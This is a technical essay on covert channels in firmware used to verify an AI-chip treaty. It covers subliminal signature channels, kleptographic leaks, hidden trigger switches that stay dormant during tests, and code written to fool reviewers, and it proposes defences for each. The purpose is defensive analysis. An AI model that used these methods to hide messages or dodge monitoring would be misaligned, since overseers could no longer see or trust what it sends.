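1. It picks a nonce *k* that shares no factor with *p* − 1.
2. It calculates *r* = *g*ᵏ mod *p*.
3. It calculates *s* = (*M* − *xr*)/*k* mod (*p* − 1).
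4. It sends *M* with the signature (*r*, *s*).

The verifier accepts the report if *g* raised to the power *M* equals *y*ʳ × *r*ˢ mod *p*. This check uses only public numbers and does not reveal *k*. But anyone who knows the signing key can rearrange step 3 and recover the nonce:

*k* = (*M* − *xr*)/*s* mod (*p* − 1)

If the firmware has put a secret in place of *k*, the receiver now has the secret.

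For example, let *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *x* = 6 and *M* = 11. The nonce 7 gives the signature (17, 9), and the nonce 3 gives (10, 13). Both signatures pass the verifier's check, and a receiver who knows *x* can recover the nonce from each. The scheme permits ten nonces for this *p*, so each signature can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

ElGamal signatures were an imperfect covert channel because some nonces were forbidden and others were very hard to recover. Simmons's *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) showed that DSA, an American standard derived from ElGamal, had neither problem. DSA's full-capacity channel still required the receiver to hold the signing key, so the receiver could also forge the sender's signature.

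Under a treaty, that requirement offers the inspected state little protection. If the verifier's firmware generates the signing key, it can generate one that the verifier already knows. Alternatively, the firmware could sign its first report with a nonce that the verifier can predict. Anyone who knows a signature's nonce can solve step 3 for *x*, so the verifier could compute the key from that report, and every later report could then carry a full-length message.

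The public numbers need checking as well. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues showed that some choices of *p* let a receiver read hidden bits after learning only part of the signing key. With one prime from the original DSA proposal, ElGamal signatures would have offered about 352 such bits, readable by anyone who did the calculation. DSA prevents this by using a group of prime size. Anderson and colleagues therefore concluded that DSA minimises hidden capacity, whereas Simmons had called it the most hospitable setting yet found for subliminal messages. The two claims concern different receivers. DSA reveals less to a receiver without the signing key, but a receiver who has the key can still read the whole nonce.

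### Signing again until the signature fits

A receiver without the signing key can still read a message if the firmware hides it in prearranged bits of the signature, such as the last eight bits of *r*. The firmware signs the report with one nonce after another until those bits match the next part of the message, and it sends only that signature. Each attempt has a 1 in 2⁸ chance of matching, so hiding eight bits takes about 256 tries, and hiding *b* bits takes about 2ᵇ.

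A processor that makes 20,000 signatures a second could try about 72 million between hourly reports, which is enough to leak 26 bits per report. The table shows how long one chip would need to leak a 256-bit key.

| Hidden bits per signature | Average number of tries | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 days 16 hours |
| 8 | 256 | 32 hours |
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 hours |
| 26 | 67 million | 10 hours |
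| 256 (message in the nonce) | 1 | 1 hour |

At eight bits per signature, the whole cluster could send two such keys in a single hourly batch.

Keeping the signing key in a separate hardware module, where the firmware can't read it, blocks the nonce channel, but the firmware can still request new signatures until one contains the bits to be leaked. The module could prevent this by signing each value of the report's counter only once. The inspected state would then have to trust the module, so the module should be simple enough to examine closely and come from someone other than the firmware's author.

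### Leaks that only the attacker can read

If firmware hides an unencrypted secret in its signatures, anyone who learns the encoding can read it. In the 1990s the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung worked out how to prevent this, in a field they named *kleptography*. The firmware contains a public key and uses it to encrypt the secret before hiding it. Only the attacker holds the matching private key. If the inspected state later takes the firmware apart and discovers the scheme, it will find only the public key and won't be able to decrypt what earlier reports carried. It will know that something leaked but not which secrets to replace.

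*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) precisely defines this kind of threat as an *algorithm-substitution attack*, in which somebody replaces an encryption program with one that produces normal-looking output but leaks the user's key. The definition favours the defender, because the person testing the program may know the users' keys and lacks only the attacker's key.

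They found two attacks that still succeed. Many encryption methods start each message with a random value, often 128 bits long, sent unencrypted. In the first attack, the substituted program replaces this value with the user's key, encrypted under the attacker's key. The second attack works like repeated signing. The program encrypts the message again and again until a secret function of the result gives the next bit of the user's key. They proved that a tester without the attacker's key can't detect the bias this creates.

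*Mass-surveillance without the State* (Bellare, Jaeger and Kane, 2015) extended the attacks to every encryption scheme that uses randomness. Its version also keeps no record of how much it has already sent, so repeatedly resetting the device would not expose it the way it might expose a program that loses its place at each reset.

Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway also proved that if an encryption scheme allows only one valid ciphertext for each message at each point in a conversation, a substituted program can't leak anything through its ciphertexts without producing one that fails to decrypt. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, objected that the proof severely limits the attacker by requiring every ciphertext to decrypt correctly, whereas a real attacker might accept one failure, for example after a special input that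 only the attacker knows to send.

That objection is easier to answer for signed reports than for encrypted messages. The inspected state can check every signature with the chip's public key and stop any report that fails before it leaves the building. The verifier can still design the firmware to fail, but each failure counts against the fault budget.

### Signatures with only one valid value

If a signature scheme allows only one valid signature per report, the firmware cannot hide information in its choice of signature. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends such a scheme and gives RSA as the example. An RSA signer converts the report into a number *h* by a fixed public rule, then uses its secret key to find a number *s* such that *s*ᵉ = *h* mod *N*, where *e* and *N* are public. If the key is properly formed, exactly one number below *N* satisfies this equation, so the inspected state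 can confirm that the firmware sent the only valid signature by checking *s*, which doesn't require the secret key.

The designers of seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban also chose RSA, mainly because neither side trusted any third party and each sensor produced about 100 million bits of data a day. If the host can insist on such a scheme, the view attributed to the NSA that Simmons's channel was easy to prevent looks reasonable.

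Specifying "RSA" is not enough to close the channel. A common modern version, RSA-PSS, mixes a random value into each signature, and anyone with the public key can read that value. A hostile signer can also publish a badly formed key that allows several valid signatures per report. The treaty can prevent the second problem by requiring *e* to be a prime larger than *N*, which guarantees a unique signature but slows checking.

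Key generation can also leak secrets. Young and Yung showed that a device can hide enough encrypted information in an ordinary-looking RSA public key for the attacker to reconstruct the private key. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, considered leaks through a public key strongly limited, because the key stays the same and so carries its message only once. An inspected state can limit them further by having each chip generate its key before it has held any secret data, so that the firmware has nothing to leak except the signing key. *Cliptography* presents a signature scheme that outsiders can't forge even if the attacker has subverted all its algorithms, including key generation. That protects against false reports in the chip's name but doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks.

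### Deterministic signing that nobody can check

Many newer signing programs calculate the nonce from the signing key and the message instead of drawing it at random, so an honest signer always produces the same signature on the same report. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, works this way. Engineers introduced the method mainly because faulty random-number generators had exposed signing keys.

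Prescribing the nonce doesn't give the inspected state the assurance that RSA does, because the verifier's check still accepts many different signatures on each report. To confirm that the firmware used the prescribed nonce, the inspected state would have to repeat the calculation. That requires the signing key, which would also let it forge reports. Asking the chip to sign the same report twice proves little, because hostile firmware can calculate its nonce from the report and the secret it is leaking, and so produce the same signature both times.

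Simmons described a compromise for systems in which the sender and receiver share one secret key. The host receives the key for each message as soon as the exchange is over and checks that the message contained nothing extra. A treaty could adapt this by giving each chip a new signing key every day and releasing the old key to the inspected state once the verifier had logged the day's reports. The inspected state could then recalculate every signature. It would catch hidden messages only after they had left, as Simmons acknowledged of his version. But a single mismatch would be strong evidence against the firmware's author, who might be deterred by knowing that any hidden message would certainly be discovered within a day.

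The signer could instead prove, without revealing the key, that it had calculated the nonce correctly. Cryptographers have built such a *zero-knowledge proof* for one signature scheme used with bitcoin, but it takes far more computation than the signature. The extra computation might be acceptable for a report sent once an hour.

### Dark Skippy and jointly made nonces

Bitcoin users face a similar problem with hardware wallets, small devices that keep signing keys off internet-connected computers. The wallet's firmware signs transactions, which then become public, so a hostile firmware author can read every signature. In August 2024 Lloyd Fournier, Nick Farrow and Robin Linus disclosed Dark Skippy, an attack in which malicious firmware could leak a wallet's master secret, typically 128 bits, through two signatures. They demonstrated the attack but knew of no case where it had been used.

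Dark Skippy is efficient because the receiver does most of the computing. The firmware uses an unusually short nonce containing 64 bits of the secret. Finding a full-length nonce from a signature is infeasible, but finding one of only 64 bits takes about 2³³ steps, which an ordinary computer can do. Simmons had already noted in a 1993 paper that either the sender or the receiver can do the computing for a low-capacity channel. At 64 bits per signature, one chip in the treaty cluster would leak a 256-bit key in four hours, and the receiver would not need to know the signing key beforehand.

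Deterministic signing is no defence, since malicious firmware simply ignores the rule. Some wallet makers had already introduced a stronger protection, known as an *anti-exfiltration* protocol, in which the wallet and the user's computer make each nonce together. Applied to the treaty cluster, with the inspected state's computer in place of the user's, it would work as follows:

1. The inspected state's computer picks a random number *t* and sends the chip a fingerprint of it, which commits the computer to *t* without revealing it.
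2. The chip picks its own number *k*₀ and sends back *R*₀ = *g* raised to the power *k*₀, which commits the chip to *k*₀.
3. The computer reveals *t*, and the chip checks it against the fingerprint.
4. The chip signs with the nonce *k* = *k*₀ + *u*, where *u* is a number that both calculate from *R*₀ and *t*.
5. The computer checks that the signature's public nonce value equals *R*₀ times *g* raised to the power *u*, and releases the report only if it does.

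The chip has to fix *k*₀ before it knows *t*, so it can't choose the final nonce to encode a message. The computer can't forge a report because it never learns *k* or the signing key. The fingerprint in step 1 stops a dishonest computer from working out the key by restarting the exchange with different values of *t* and comparing the resulting signatures. The protocol therefore meets the inspected state's need for certification without weakening the verifier's authentication.

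Once the chip has received *t*, it can work out the signature and, if the result doesn't suit its message, still fake a crash and start again. With unlimited restarts, this is equivalent to repeated signing. The inspected state therefore has to count each abandoned attempt as a fault. At three faults a month, the chips could influence only a few bits, but a system that retried after every failure without recording it would reopen the channel.

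The same approach works for other random numbers in a report. If a communication protocol requires the chip to send a random session number or a block of random padding, the firmware can send a secret instead, without any mathematics. A counter can replace many of these values, and where a protocol needs randomness, the inspected state can supply the random values.

### Rewriting the signature on its way out

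Desmedt proposed removing hidden messages during transmission. For treaty verification, he suggested that the host country act as an *active warden*, which changes the messages passing through it as well as reading them. In his scheme, instead of attaching a signature, the device proves to the receiver through a series of questions and answers that it holds the secret key behind the message.

The device begins each round by sending a number *X* that should be random. The warden multiplies *X* by its own random value before passing it on. The result is equally likely to be any permitted number, whatever the device chose, so the receiver learns nothing from it. When the device later answers a question about *X*, the warden checks the answer and adjusts it to match the change. The receiver can still confirm that the device approved the message, and the warden never learns the secret key. Desmedt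 also had the receiver and the warden choose the questions jointly, so the receiver couldn't hide instructions to the device in them.

He acknowledged that one bit can still leak. The device can send an invalid answer, which forces the warden to halt, and the receiver will notice that the message never completed. He did not count this as subliminal because the warden sees it happen and can act on it. For an inspected state, such a halt is one more event to count against the fault budget.

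Desmedt's proof convinces only the party taking part in it, at the time. This is a drawback for a treaty, because a verifier that received a "non-compliant" report would have no proof to show other governments. Desmedt also offered a scheme that produces lasting signatures, in which the device and the warden jointly choose the random values, but he considered it less practical.

In 2015 Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz generalised the idea under the name *reverse firewall*. Unlike an ordinary firewall, it protects the owner from harmful messages going out rather than coming in. It holds none of the device's secrets, and if it fails or becomes compromised, an honest device is no less secure than it was without one. That should make it acceptable to the verifier as well.

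A reverse firewall can rewrite a signature by itself only if the scheme lets an outsider turn one valid signature into another that looks completely fresh. Some schemes allow this, but not the common ones. With ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA, an outsider can convert each signature into just one other valid signature. The inspected state can remove one bit of the covert channel by always sending the version with the smaller number. To remove the rest, it needs the chip to cooperate in generating the nonce.

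### Post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break RSA, DSA and ECDSA, so governments have begun to replace them. ML-DSA, the main American standard for post-quantum signatures, dates from August 2024. It makes the problem of covert channels much worse because its signatures are large and most of their content depends on the signer's nonce.

An ML-DSA signature at the middle of the scheme's three security levels is 3,309 bytes long. Its nonce consists of 1,280 numbers of 20 bits each, or 25,600 bits. The signature contains each number plus a small correction that depends on the signing key. A receiver who knows the key can subtract the corrections and read nearly all 25,600 bits. A receiver without the key can still read the leading bits of each number, roughly half of the total, because the corrections barely change them.

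A capacity of 25,600 bits per report brings model weights closer to being at risk, despite their size. The 64-chip cluster would still need about 560 years to send a terabyte, but an installation with 10,000 chips, each reporting once an hour, would need about three and a half years. Using fewer signatures would lengthen that time in proportion, so a large installation could slow the leak by combining its hourly reports under one signature.

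The standard has a deterministic mode, but as with Ed25519, the verifier's check doesn't show whether the signer used it. Joint nonces are also harder to arrange, because an ML-DSA signer typically discards several trial nonces before finding one that gives a safe signature, and whether a nonce is safe depends on the signing key. The inspected state therefore can't distinguish an honest rejection from one made to select a signature more useful for leaking data. SLH-DSA, a second American standard published at the same time, puts a value of 128 to 256 bits directly into each signature. An honest signer derives this value from a secret key, but the verifier's check accepts any value, so a hostile signer could write an encryption key there.

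A treaty could avoid these standards for now. Future quantum computers might decrypt data recorded today, but a signature only has to resist forgery until the verifier has received and logged the report. RSA with fixed padding would therefore be adequate until a quantum computer can break it.

For the period after that, the family of methods behind SLH-DSA may work. In a *one-time signature* built from hash functions, the signer publishes fingerprints of a set of secret numbers in advance, then signs by revealing some of the numbers. The message determines which ones. To produce a second valid signature on the same report, the firmware would have to find two numbers with the same fingerprint, which is infeasible with a good hash function. Each one-time key can sign only one report, but a chip that reports hourly needs only 8,760 keys a year, and the report's counter can determine which key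 it uses. The published standards add a random value that this design would have to omit, so the two states would need cryptographers to agree on a custom version.

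## Hidden switches that keep a leak dormant during tests

The author of firmware that can leak through a signature or a status code can delay the leak with a *hidden switch*, a planted feature that changes the device's behaviour only when a secret event, the *trigger*, occurs. Until then the firmware sends the same reports as firmware without a leak, so the inspected state can test it for months without finding anything. The concern comes from nuclear arms control, where engineers encountered it in equipment that shows the result of a secret measurement only as a single light.

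### From a secret measurement to a pass or fail light

An inspector can confirm with a gamma-ray detector that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium, but the detailed measurement would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), concern about such leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, trace attempts to solve the problem to an American field test in 1967.

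An information barrier keeps those details from the inspector. For plutonium it works roughly as follows:

1. A detector inside the barrier records the energies of the gamma rays.
2. Software calculates how much of the plutonium is plutonium-240, an isotope that is scarce in weapons-grade material.
3. The software compares the answer with an agreed limit, such as 10 per cent.
4. A "pass" or "fail" light comes on outside the barrier.
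5. The software erases the measurement.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that the comparison in step 3 makes the result safe to share. A mass of up to four kilograms, measured to the nearest gram, has about 4,000 possible values and carries 12 bits, whereas a light that shows only whether the mass exceeds a threshold carries at most one. The threshold has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could reset it before each measurement could halve the range of possible masses each time and find the mass in 12 measurements.

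*Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) applied these ideas to a storage site at Mayak, Russia, for plutonium from nuclear weapons. Russia would build the measuring equipment, so that it could be sure its secrets were safe, and American inspectors would rely on the lights. One device would check every canister on arrival. Another would test a random sample more thoroughly to determine whether plutonium was present, its isotopes and mass, and whether it was metal rather than oxide.

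The barrier that protected Russia's secrets also prevented the Americans from checking how the equipment had reached its answer. Russia could have built in a switch that, on a secret signal, turned on the "pass" light for a canister without the declared plutonium. The inspectors could test the equipment on known radioactive sources, but Geelhood and colleagues warned that such tests would miss the switch unless Russia, as the host, had to supply the trigger. They added that if the inspectors couldn't trust the equipment, it would be much cheaper to take the host's word about the canisters. Six years later, Tolk also warned that performance testing "will NOT detect" such a switch.

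### Turning the switch round

In treaty firmware, the verifier would plant the hidden switch, and triggering it would start a leak. The fear at Mayak was instead that a switch would help a host cheat an inspector.

| | Mayak equipment | Treaty firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the code | Host | Verifier |
| Who holds the device | Host | Inspected state |
| Who supplies the trigger | Host, on the spot | Verifier, from a distance, or the firmware itself |
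| What the switch does | Shows a false "pass" | Hides a secret in a correct report |

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) wrote in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that a hidden function in an information barrier could help an inspector steal secrets or help a host fake a result. They thought it might never be possible to prove satisfactorily that a barrier had no such function. MacArthur and colleagues expected hosts to refuse any "black box" from the monitoring party, meaning any part of the design that the host did not fully understand.

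A test that doesn't include the trigger can't reveal what the trigger does, whichever side planted the switch. When the verifier supplies the chip, the same demand for complete documentation and source code comes from the inspected state.

The inspected state now has the advantage of holding the device that might contain a hidden switch. At Mayak, the host could have aimed a radio signal at its own equipment while the inspectors stood beside it. A verifier can't do that to chips in another country's data centre. Its trigger has to arrive over the network, come in with a visiting inspector, or already be in the firmware. The inspected state can record everything that reaches the chips, test spare ones for as long as it likes, and cut off the reports if it becomes suspicious.

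Checks against known samples lose most of their value. The American inspectors could place a known source in front of the detector and see whether the right light came on. Leaking firmware gives the right verdict every time, so the inspected state has to examine everything else in the report. A missed leak is also harder to correct than a bad measurement, because inspectors can measure a doubtful canister again but the inspected state can't take back a leaked key. MacArthur and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which the host needs total confidence that its secrets are safe while the monitoring party needs only "appropriate" confidence in the result.

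### What could serve as a trigger

A trigger can be anything that the firmware can detect and that the inspected state is unlikely to reproduce in a test:

- *A value in the verifier's challenge.* A challenge is a fresh number that the verifier sends and the chip must include in its signed report. One particular value, or any value that passes a secret test, could start the leak.
- *A date.* The firmware could behave honestly until an agreed day, after certification has finished.
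- *A counter.* If each chip reports hourly, its 20,000th report comes a little over two years after installation.
- *A rare sequence of events.* If the verifier can make eight kinds of routine request, there are 8²⁰, or 2⁶⁰, possible sequences of 20 requests.
- *A physical signal.* Radio, light, sound or a disturbance in the power supply could reach a component that acts as a receiver.
- *The data on the chip.* The leak could begin only when the chip holds a very large model. It could also wait for a phrase that the verifier has published online, in the expectation that the inspected state will collect it as training data.

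Some treaty designs would give the verifier more inputs to the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe one in which a chip runs a job only after receiving the verifier's signature approving it. If the signature scheme allows more than one valid signature on an approval, the verifier could trigger the leak by choosing which one to send.

A trigger is a hidden message sent into the chip, and its capacity is calculated in the same way as that of a hidden message sent out. If the verifier is allowed to send its hourly request at any of 100 distinguishable moments, ten requests can carry 66 bits through their timing alone.

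### Why random tests miss the trigger

A 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values. If the trigger is one of them, a billion random tests together have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of hitting it. Even at a billion tests a second, trying half the values would take about 290 years.

The firmware's author can choose the length of the trigger, and a longer one adds almost no overhead. The table compares four lengths. The last column shows the average wait before a random challenge sets off the switch by accident, assuming the 64-chip cluster receives one such challenge for each of its 560,000 reports a year.

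| Trigger length | Chance that a billion random tests hit it | Average wait for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | Almost certain | 2 years |
| 32 bits | 21% | 7,700 years |
| 40 bits | 0.09% | 2 million years |
| 64 bits | 0.000000005% | 33 trillion years |

Tests work much better when the trigger lies in a small range that the tester knows about. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a gamma-ray detector. In its scenario, a host secretly removes a tenth of the material from a warhead and alters the detector's software to duplicate 10 per cent of the counts, but only between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection. The inspector takes 100 measurements of a harmless source before handing over the equipment and repeats them when it comes back. Both rounds use the same random settings, including clock times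 between 1 and 4 pm. In the experiment, 38 of the 100 repeated measurements differed enough to raise an alarm. Another attack, triggered by an unusual total count, raised 70 alarms.

Both triggers were among the conditions the test varied. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledged that a switch that responded only to weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would have escaped detection, because they tested with caesium. They compared such switches to the one in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software cut emissions properly only during official tests. They also doubted that their method would help much with information barriers, whose output of one to six bits leaves little to compare.

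An inspected state that copied the method would have no clean baseline. The inspector in the experiment had recorded the equipment's behaviour before anyone could tamper with it, but a switch in the verifier's firmware would be there from the beginning. However, while nuclear inspectors can't borrow a warhead for their tests, the inspected state owns the models that might trigger the switch. It can load them onto an isolated chip and examine the reports without sending any to the verifier. This would expose a switch triggered by a model's size, but not one that also required a 64-bit challenge.

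### Removing inputs, memory and clocks

Geelhood and colleagues tried to keep any signal that could trigger a hidden switch from reaching it. They looked for every input the host could influence, including the weight of a canister and the value of its bar code. Even a push button worried them, because the length of a press or the interval between two presses could be a signal. Their remedy was a simple circuit between the button and the computer that registered only that somebody had pressed it. Strict procedures would govern the order and timing of the presses. The inspected state could likewise pass the verifier's requests to the firmware at fixed times and in a fixed order.

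They wanted engineers to ground the wires of unused ports so that no signal could enter. To rule out a radio trigger, they proposed shielding the equipment and bombarding the sensors with radio energy over a wide range of frequencies, for example from a radar gun. Radio triggers are less of a risk for an inspected state than they were for the Mayak inspectors, because the state controls the building, but it might apply the same tests to equipment that visiting inspectors could approach.

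Memory can hold the pieces of a trigger as they arrive, or a stolen key until it can be sent out. Geelhood and colleagues recommended memory chips no larger than the job required, with any unused part disabled or erased. Storage that keeps its data without power should have known contents, which the equipment would reload or check whenever it started up or shut down. The part that collected the gamma-ray data had to clear its memory before each measurement so that it couldn't substitute an old result for a new one. Under a treaty, clearing working memory before each report would prevent the firmware from assembling a 64-bit trigger out of 64 harmless-looking requests.

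Clearing the memory works less well for firmware that has to run all the time. Geelhood and colleagues wanted inspectors to verify the state of the equipment before each use, but Baker and colleagues note that on-chip checks require certain firmware to be continuously present. That firmware must also store some values, such as the number of its last report. This makes removing the clock less useful, because the firmware can use the number of hourly reports to estimate roughly how much time has passed. The inspected country can still test for a trigger based on the report number if its testers can set the counter. Ten years of hourly reports use only about 88,000 values, so they can try them all.

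Geelhood and colleagues preferred lights to a screen for outputs, since a screen could show classified information. Inspectors could use a screen while the equipment measured harmless test sources, provided that somebody disconnected the screen before a secret measurement and the equipment could not detect which mode it was in. Equipment that could detect the mode might work properly only while inspectors were checking it. One simple piece of software was to control both the lights and when they came on.

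Restricting the output also makes a dormant leak easier to catch, because the switch must stay on longer. If the firmware can hide a message in a signature's nonce, it can leak a 256-bit key in one of the 5.6 million reports that the cluster sends in ten years. An inspected state that examined a random 1 per cent of reports would probably miss that report, even if it could recognise the message. If each report has only one valid signature and the cluster may report just three faults a month, the same key takes about six months to leak. A statistical detector can then use reports from before the trigger as the clean sample it needs.

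The compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, could insert a switch that does not appear in the source. Geelhood and colleagues preferred an open-source compiler and allowed only one for each programming language. The host would give the inspectors a copy of the compiler with full instructions, and the inspectors would use it to rebuild the software and check that the result matched the installed version exactly. They also wanted source code that did not depend on one particular compiler, because such dependence could make a switch easier to hide. In a treaty where the verifier supplies the firmware, the inspected state would do the rebuilding.

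A more radical solution is to use no software. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a barrier from about 500 separate components, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. Only 15 of them handle the sensitive signal, but the researchers accept that somebody could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. This option isn't available for AI chips, because the checks depend on code running beside the workload, and a designer could also hide a trigger among the tens of billions of transistors in a modern AI chip.

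### The challenge that the verifier chooses

After all these inputs are removed, the challenge remains because the verifier needs it. Without a challenge, the inspected state could run its chips honestly for a while, store the signed reports, and send them later while the chips did forbidden work. A counter in each report prevents the state from using the same report twice, but it doesn't show when the chip made the report. A chip can't sign a challenge number before receiving it, so a report that includes the number must have been made after the verifier sent it. A trusted clock could provide the time instead, but the verifier would have to believe that the inspected state hadn't changed it, and the firmware could use the date as a trigger.

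The challenge is useful only if it is unpredictable and reaches the chip in a form that the verifier can check. These properties also suit a trigger. A 256-bit challenge has room for an encrypted instruction specifying which secret to send, and it would look like any other random number to the inspected state.

The Mayak guidance contains a milder version of this problem. Inspectors could check the installed software by typing in a value of their choice, which the equipment would use to calculate a fingerprint of its own program. The host couldn't prepare the right answer without knowing the value in advance. Geelhood and colleagues limited the danger by accepting only a few characters and disconnecting the keyboard before any secret measurement began. Treaty firmware can't separate the check from the secret work in this way, because the verifier wants proof of what a chip is doing while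 the secrets are in its memory.

The two states can instead generate the challenge together. The inspected state commits to a random number, as in the protocol for joint nonces, before the verifier sends its own. The inspected state's computer then combines the two and passes only the result to the chip, because the verifier could still put a trigger in its number if the firmware received it separately. After the report arrives, the inspected state discloses its number and the verifier checks the combination. Neither side can choose the result, and the inspected state can't prepare a report in advance because it doesn't know what the verifier will send.

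Joint challenges also make random testing far more informative. The verifier can no longer send a 64-bit trigger, and one would take trillions of years to occur by chance. A trigger likely to occur within ten years could be no longer than about 22 bits, and a billion random tests would produce it more than 200 times. At 20,000 reports a second, a billion tests take about 14 hours. If none revealed a leak, the inspected state could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a leak during ten years of service was below 2 per cent.

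That figure holds only if the tests reproduce everything else the firmware can detect, including its counter, its memory and the kind of model on the chip. The tester must also be able to recognise a leak. A billion reports with freely chosen nonces could contain hundreds of hidden messages and still pass every signature check, so joint challenges need to be combined with signatures that have only one valid value.

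If the verifier insists on choosing the challenge alone, the inspected state has to rely on inspecting the code that handles it. Honest firmware only needs to copy the challenge into the text that the chip signs, so reviewers can trace it from arrival and look for any instruction that compares it with another value or uses it to decide what happens next. They may find a switch but be unable to operate it. Vavrek and colleagues mention the attack on xz, a widely used compression program, as an example of an advanced threat. The backdoor found there in 2024 obeyed only commands signed with the attacker's private key, so the people who analyzed it could see that it accepted commands but couldn't issue any themselves.

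## Reviewing the source code and proving what it can reveal

A tester can try only some of the inputs firmware might receive, but a reviewer with the source code can work out how the firmware would handle any of them. Geelhood and colleagues wanted inspectors at Mayak to receive commented source code, build instructions and explanations of the algorithms, because reverse-engineering a finished program would cost a huge amount. They also wanted software that never modified itself and avoided large input and output libraries. They preferred it to run with little or no operating system, since they considered operating systems generally impossible to authenticate. An inspected state could ask the verifier for the same things before agreeing to run its firmware.

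### Following a secret through the code

The reviewer has to find every path from secret data to something the verifier can observe. The verifier can observe each report's text, its signature, its place in the batch, its arrival time and whether it arrives at all. The reviewer works forwards from each secret, marking every variable that depends on it as secret too, and then backwards from each observable feature, marking everything that influences it. A secret may leak wherever the two sets of marks overlap.

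A reviewer can follow copies of a secret fairly easily, but a secret that only decides which instruction runs next is harder to spot. For example, firmware that signals a key bit by choosing between the temperature and delay codes never copies the key into the report. The reviewer therefore has to mark everything the firmware does inside a branch that depends on a secret, including how long it takes. The reviewer also has to mark stored values, because one routine might save part of a key that another uses months later.

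Suppose the owner of the 64-chip cluster has given the verifier fingerprints of 1,000 permitted jobs. Each chip must confirm that its current job is on the list without revealing which one it is. The firmware might do this as follows:

```
check(job, permitted):
    for i = 1 to 1000:
        if permitted[i] == job:
            return COMPLIANT
    return NON_COMPLIANT
```

The function returns the correct verdict, but it stops as soon as it finds a match. If each comparison takes a microsecond, finding job 1 takes 1 microsecond and finding job 900 takes 900. A verifier that can time the report to the microsecond learns which job the chip is running. The timing leaks about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) from a report that should reveal only that the job is permitted.

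The repair is to remove the early exit:

```
check(job, permitted):
    found = 0
    for i = 1 to 1000:
        found = found OR same(permitted[i], job)
    return found
```

Here `same` compares every byte of the two fingerprints before it returns 1 or 0. The loop makes 1,000 comparisons whatever the job is, and no branch depends on the secret.

A compiler may undo this repair by putting the early exit back to save time, since the answer can't change once `found` is 1. The processor can also make safe-looking source code leak. For example, the ARM Cortex-M3, a small processor, takes longer to multiply some numbers than others (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, 2024). Holding each report until a fixed release time hides these timing differences, provided that equipment outside the firmware holds it.

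### Code written to fool reviewers

The Underhanded C Contest, run by engineering professor Scott Craver, gives some idea of how well a hostile author can hide a fault in a short program. Entrants write C programs that look harmless but secretly misbehave. They earn extra points if the fault, once found, looks like an innocent mistake.

Entrants in the 2008 contest had to write a program that blocked out rectangles in an image, as a censor would black out names in a document, but left some way to recover what was underneath. Even a faint trace counted, because an attacker who knows that a hidden word is one of two possibilities needs only enough information to tell them apart. *2008 Winners* (Craver, 2009) reports more than 100 entries, many of which scrambled the hidden pixels in a way that an attacker could reverse, or attached the original data to the end of the file.

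John Meacham won with a 55-line program. It used an image format that stores brightness as ordinary decimal numbers, commonly from 0 to 255, and replaced each digit inside the rectangle with a zero. A dark 7 became 0, and a bright 212 became 000. Both mean zero, so the rectangle looked solid black on screen, but the file still preserved the number of digits in each original value. The digit count distinguishes three ranges of brightness, or up to 1.6 bits per number, which is enough to recover the text from a scan of black print on white paper.

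Running the program on two images that differed only inside the rectangle would have caught the leak, because the output files should have been identical but would have differed. A reviewer tracing the hidden pixels through the code could also have noticed that they controlled the number of characters in the output. Proving bad intent would have been harder. Meacham said handling one character at a time worked around a problem with a standard C function, and a version without the leak would have been longer or had more bugs.

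Craver set the 2015 task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. Entrants wrote the part of an information barrier that compares a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum with a reference and returns "yes" or "no". The function had to work properly in general but return "yes" for a fake warhead under conditions the host could arrange.

The winner, Åkesson (2016), published all 66 lines of his source code in *Faking Fissile Material* and challenged readers to find the flaw. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) explains how it worked. Two of the program's files used the same name, `float_t`, for a type of number. One file defined it as eight bytes long, while the other took a four-byte definition from C's standard mathematics library. When the first file passed a spectrum to the second, the second read each eight-byte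 number as two four-byte numbers.

As a result, the comparison covered only the first half of the spectrum and compressed the values so that 10 and 1,000 looked similar. A host could exploit both effects by leaving a little plutonium in the fake warhead and adding another source that showed up in the second half. The added source would satisfy a separate check on total energy, and the comparison would ignore it.

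Craver praised the entry because nothing else in the code looked suspicious to anyone who missed the mismatch. Requiring every file to include the header that declares its own functions would have exposed it, because the compiler would then have processed both definitions together and rejected them. Testers could also have found it by altering only the second half of a spectrum and checking whether the similarity score changed. If the sizes were reversed, the same kind of mistake could leak data, because the function would read twice as far as it should, into adjacent memory.

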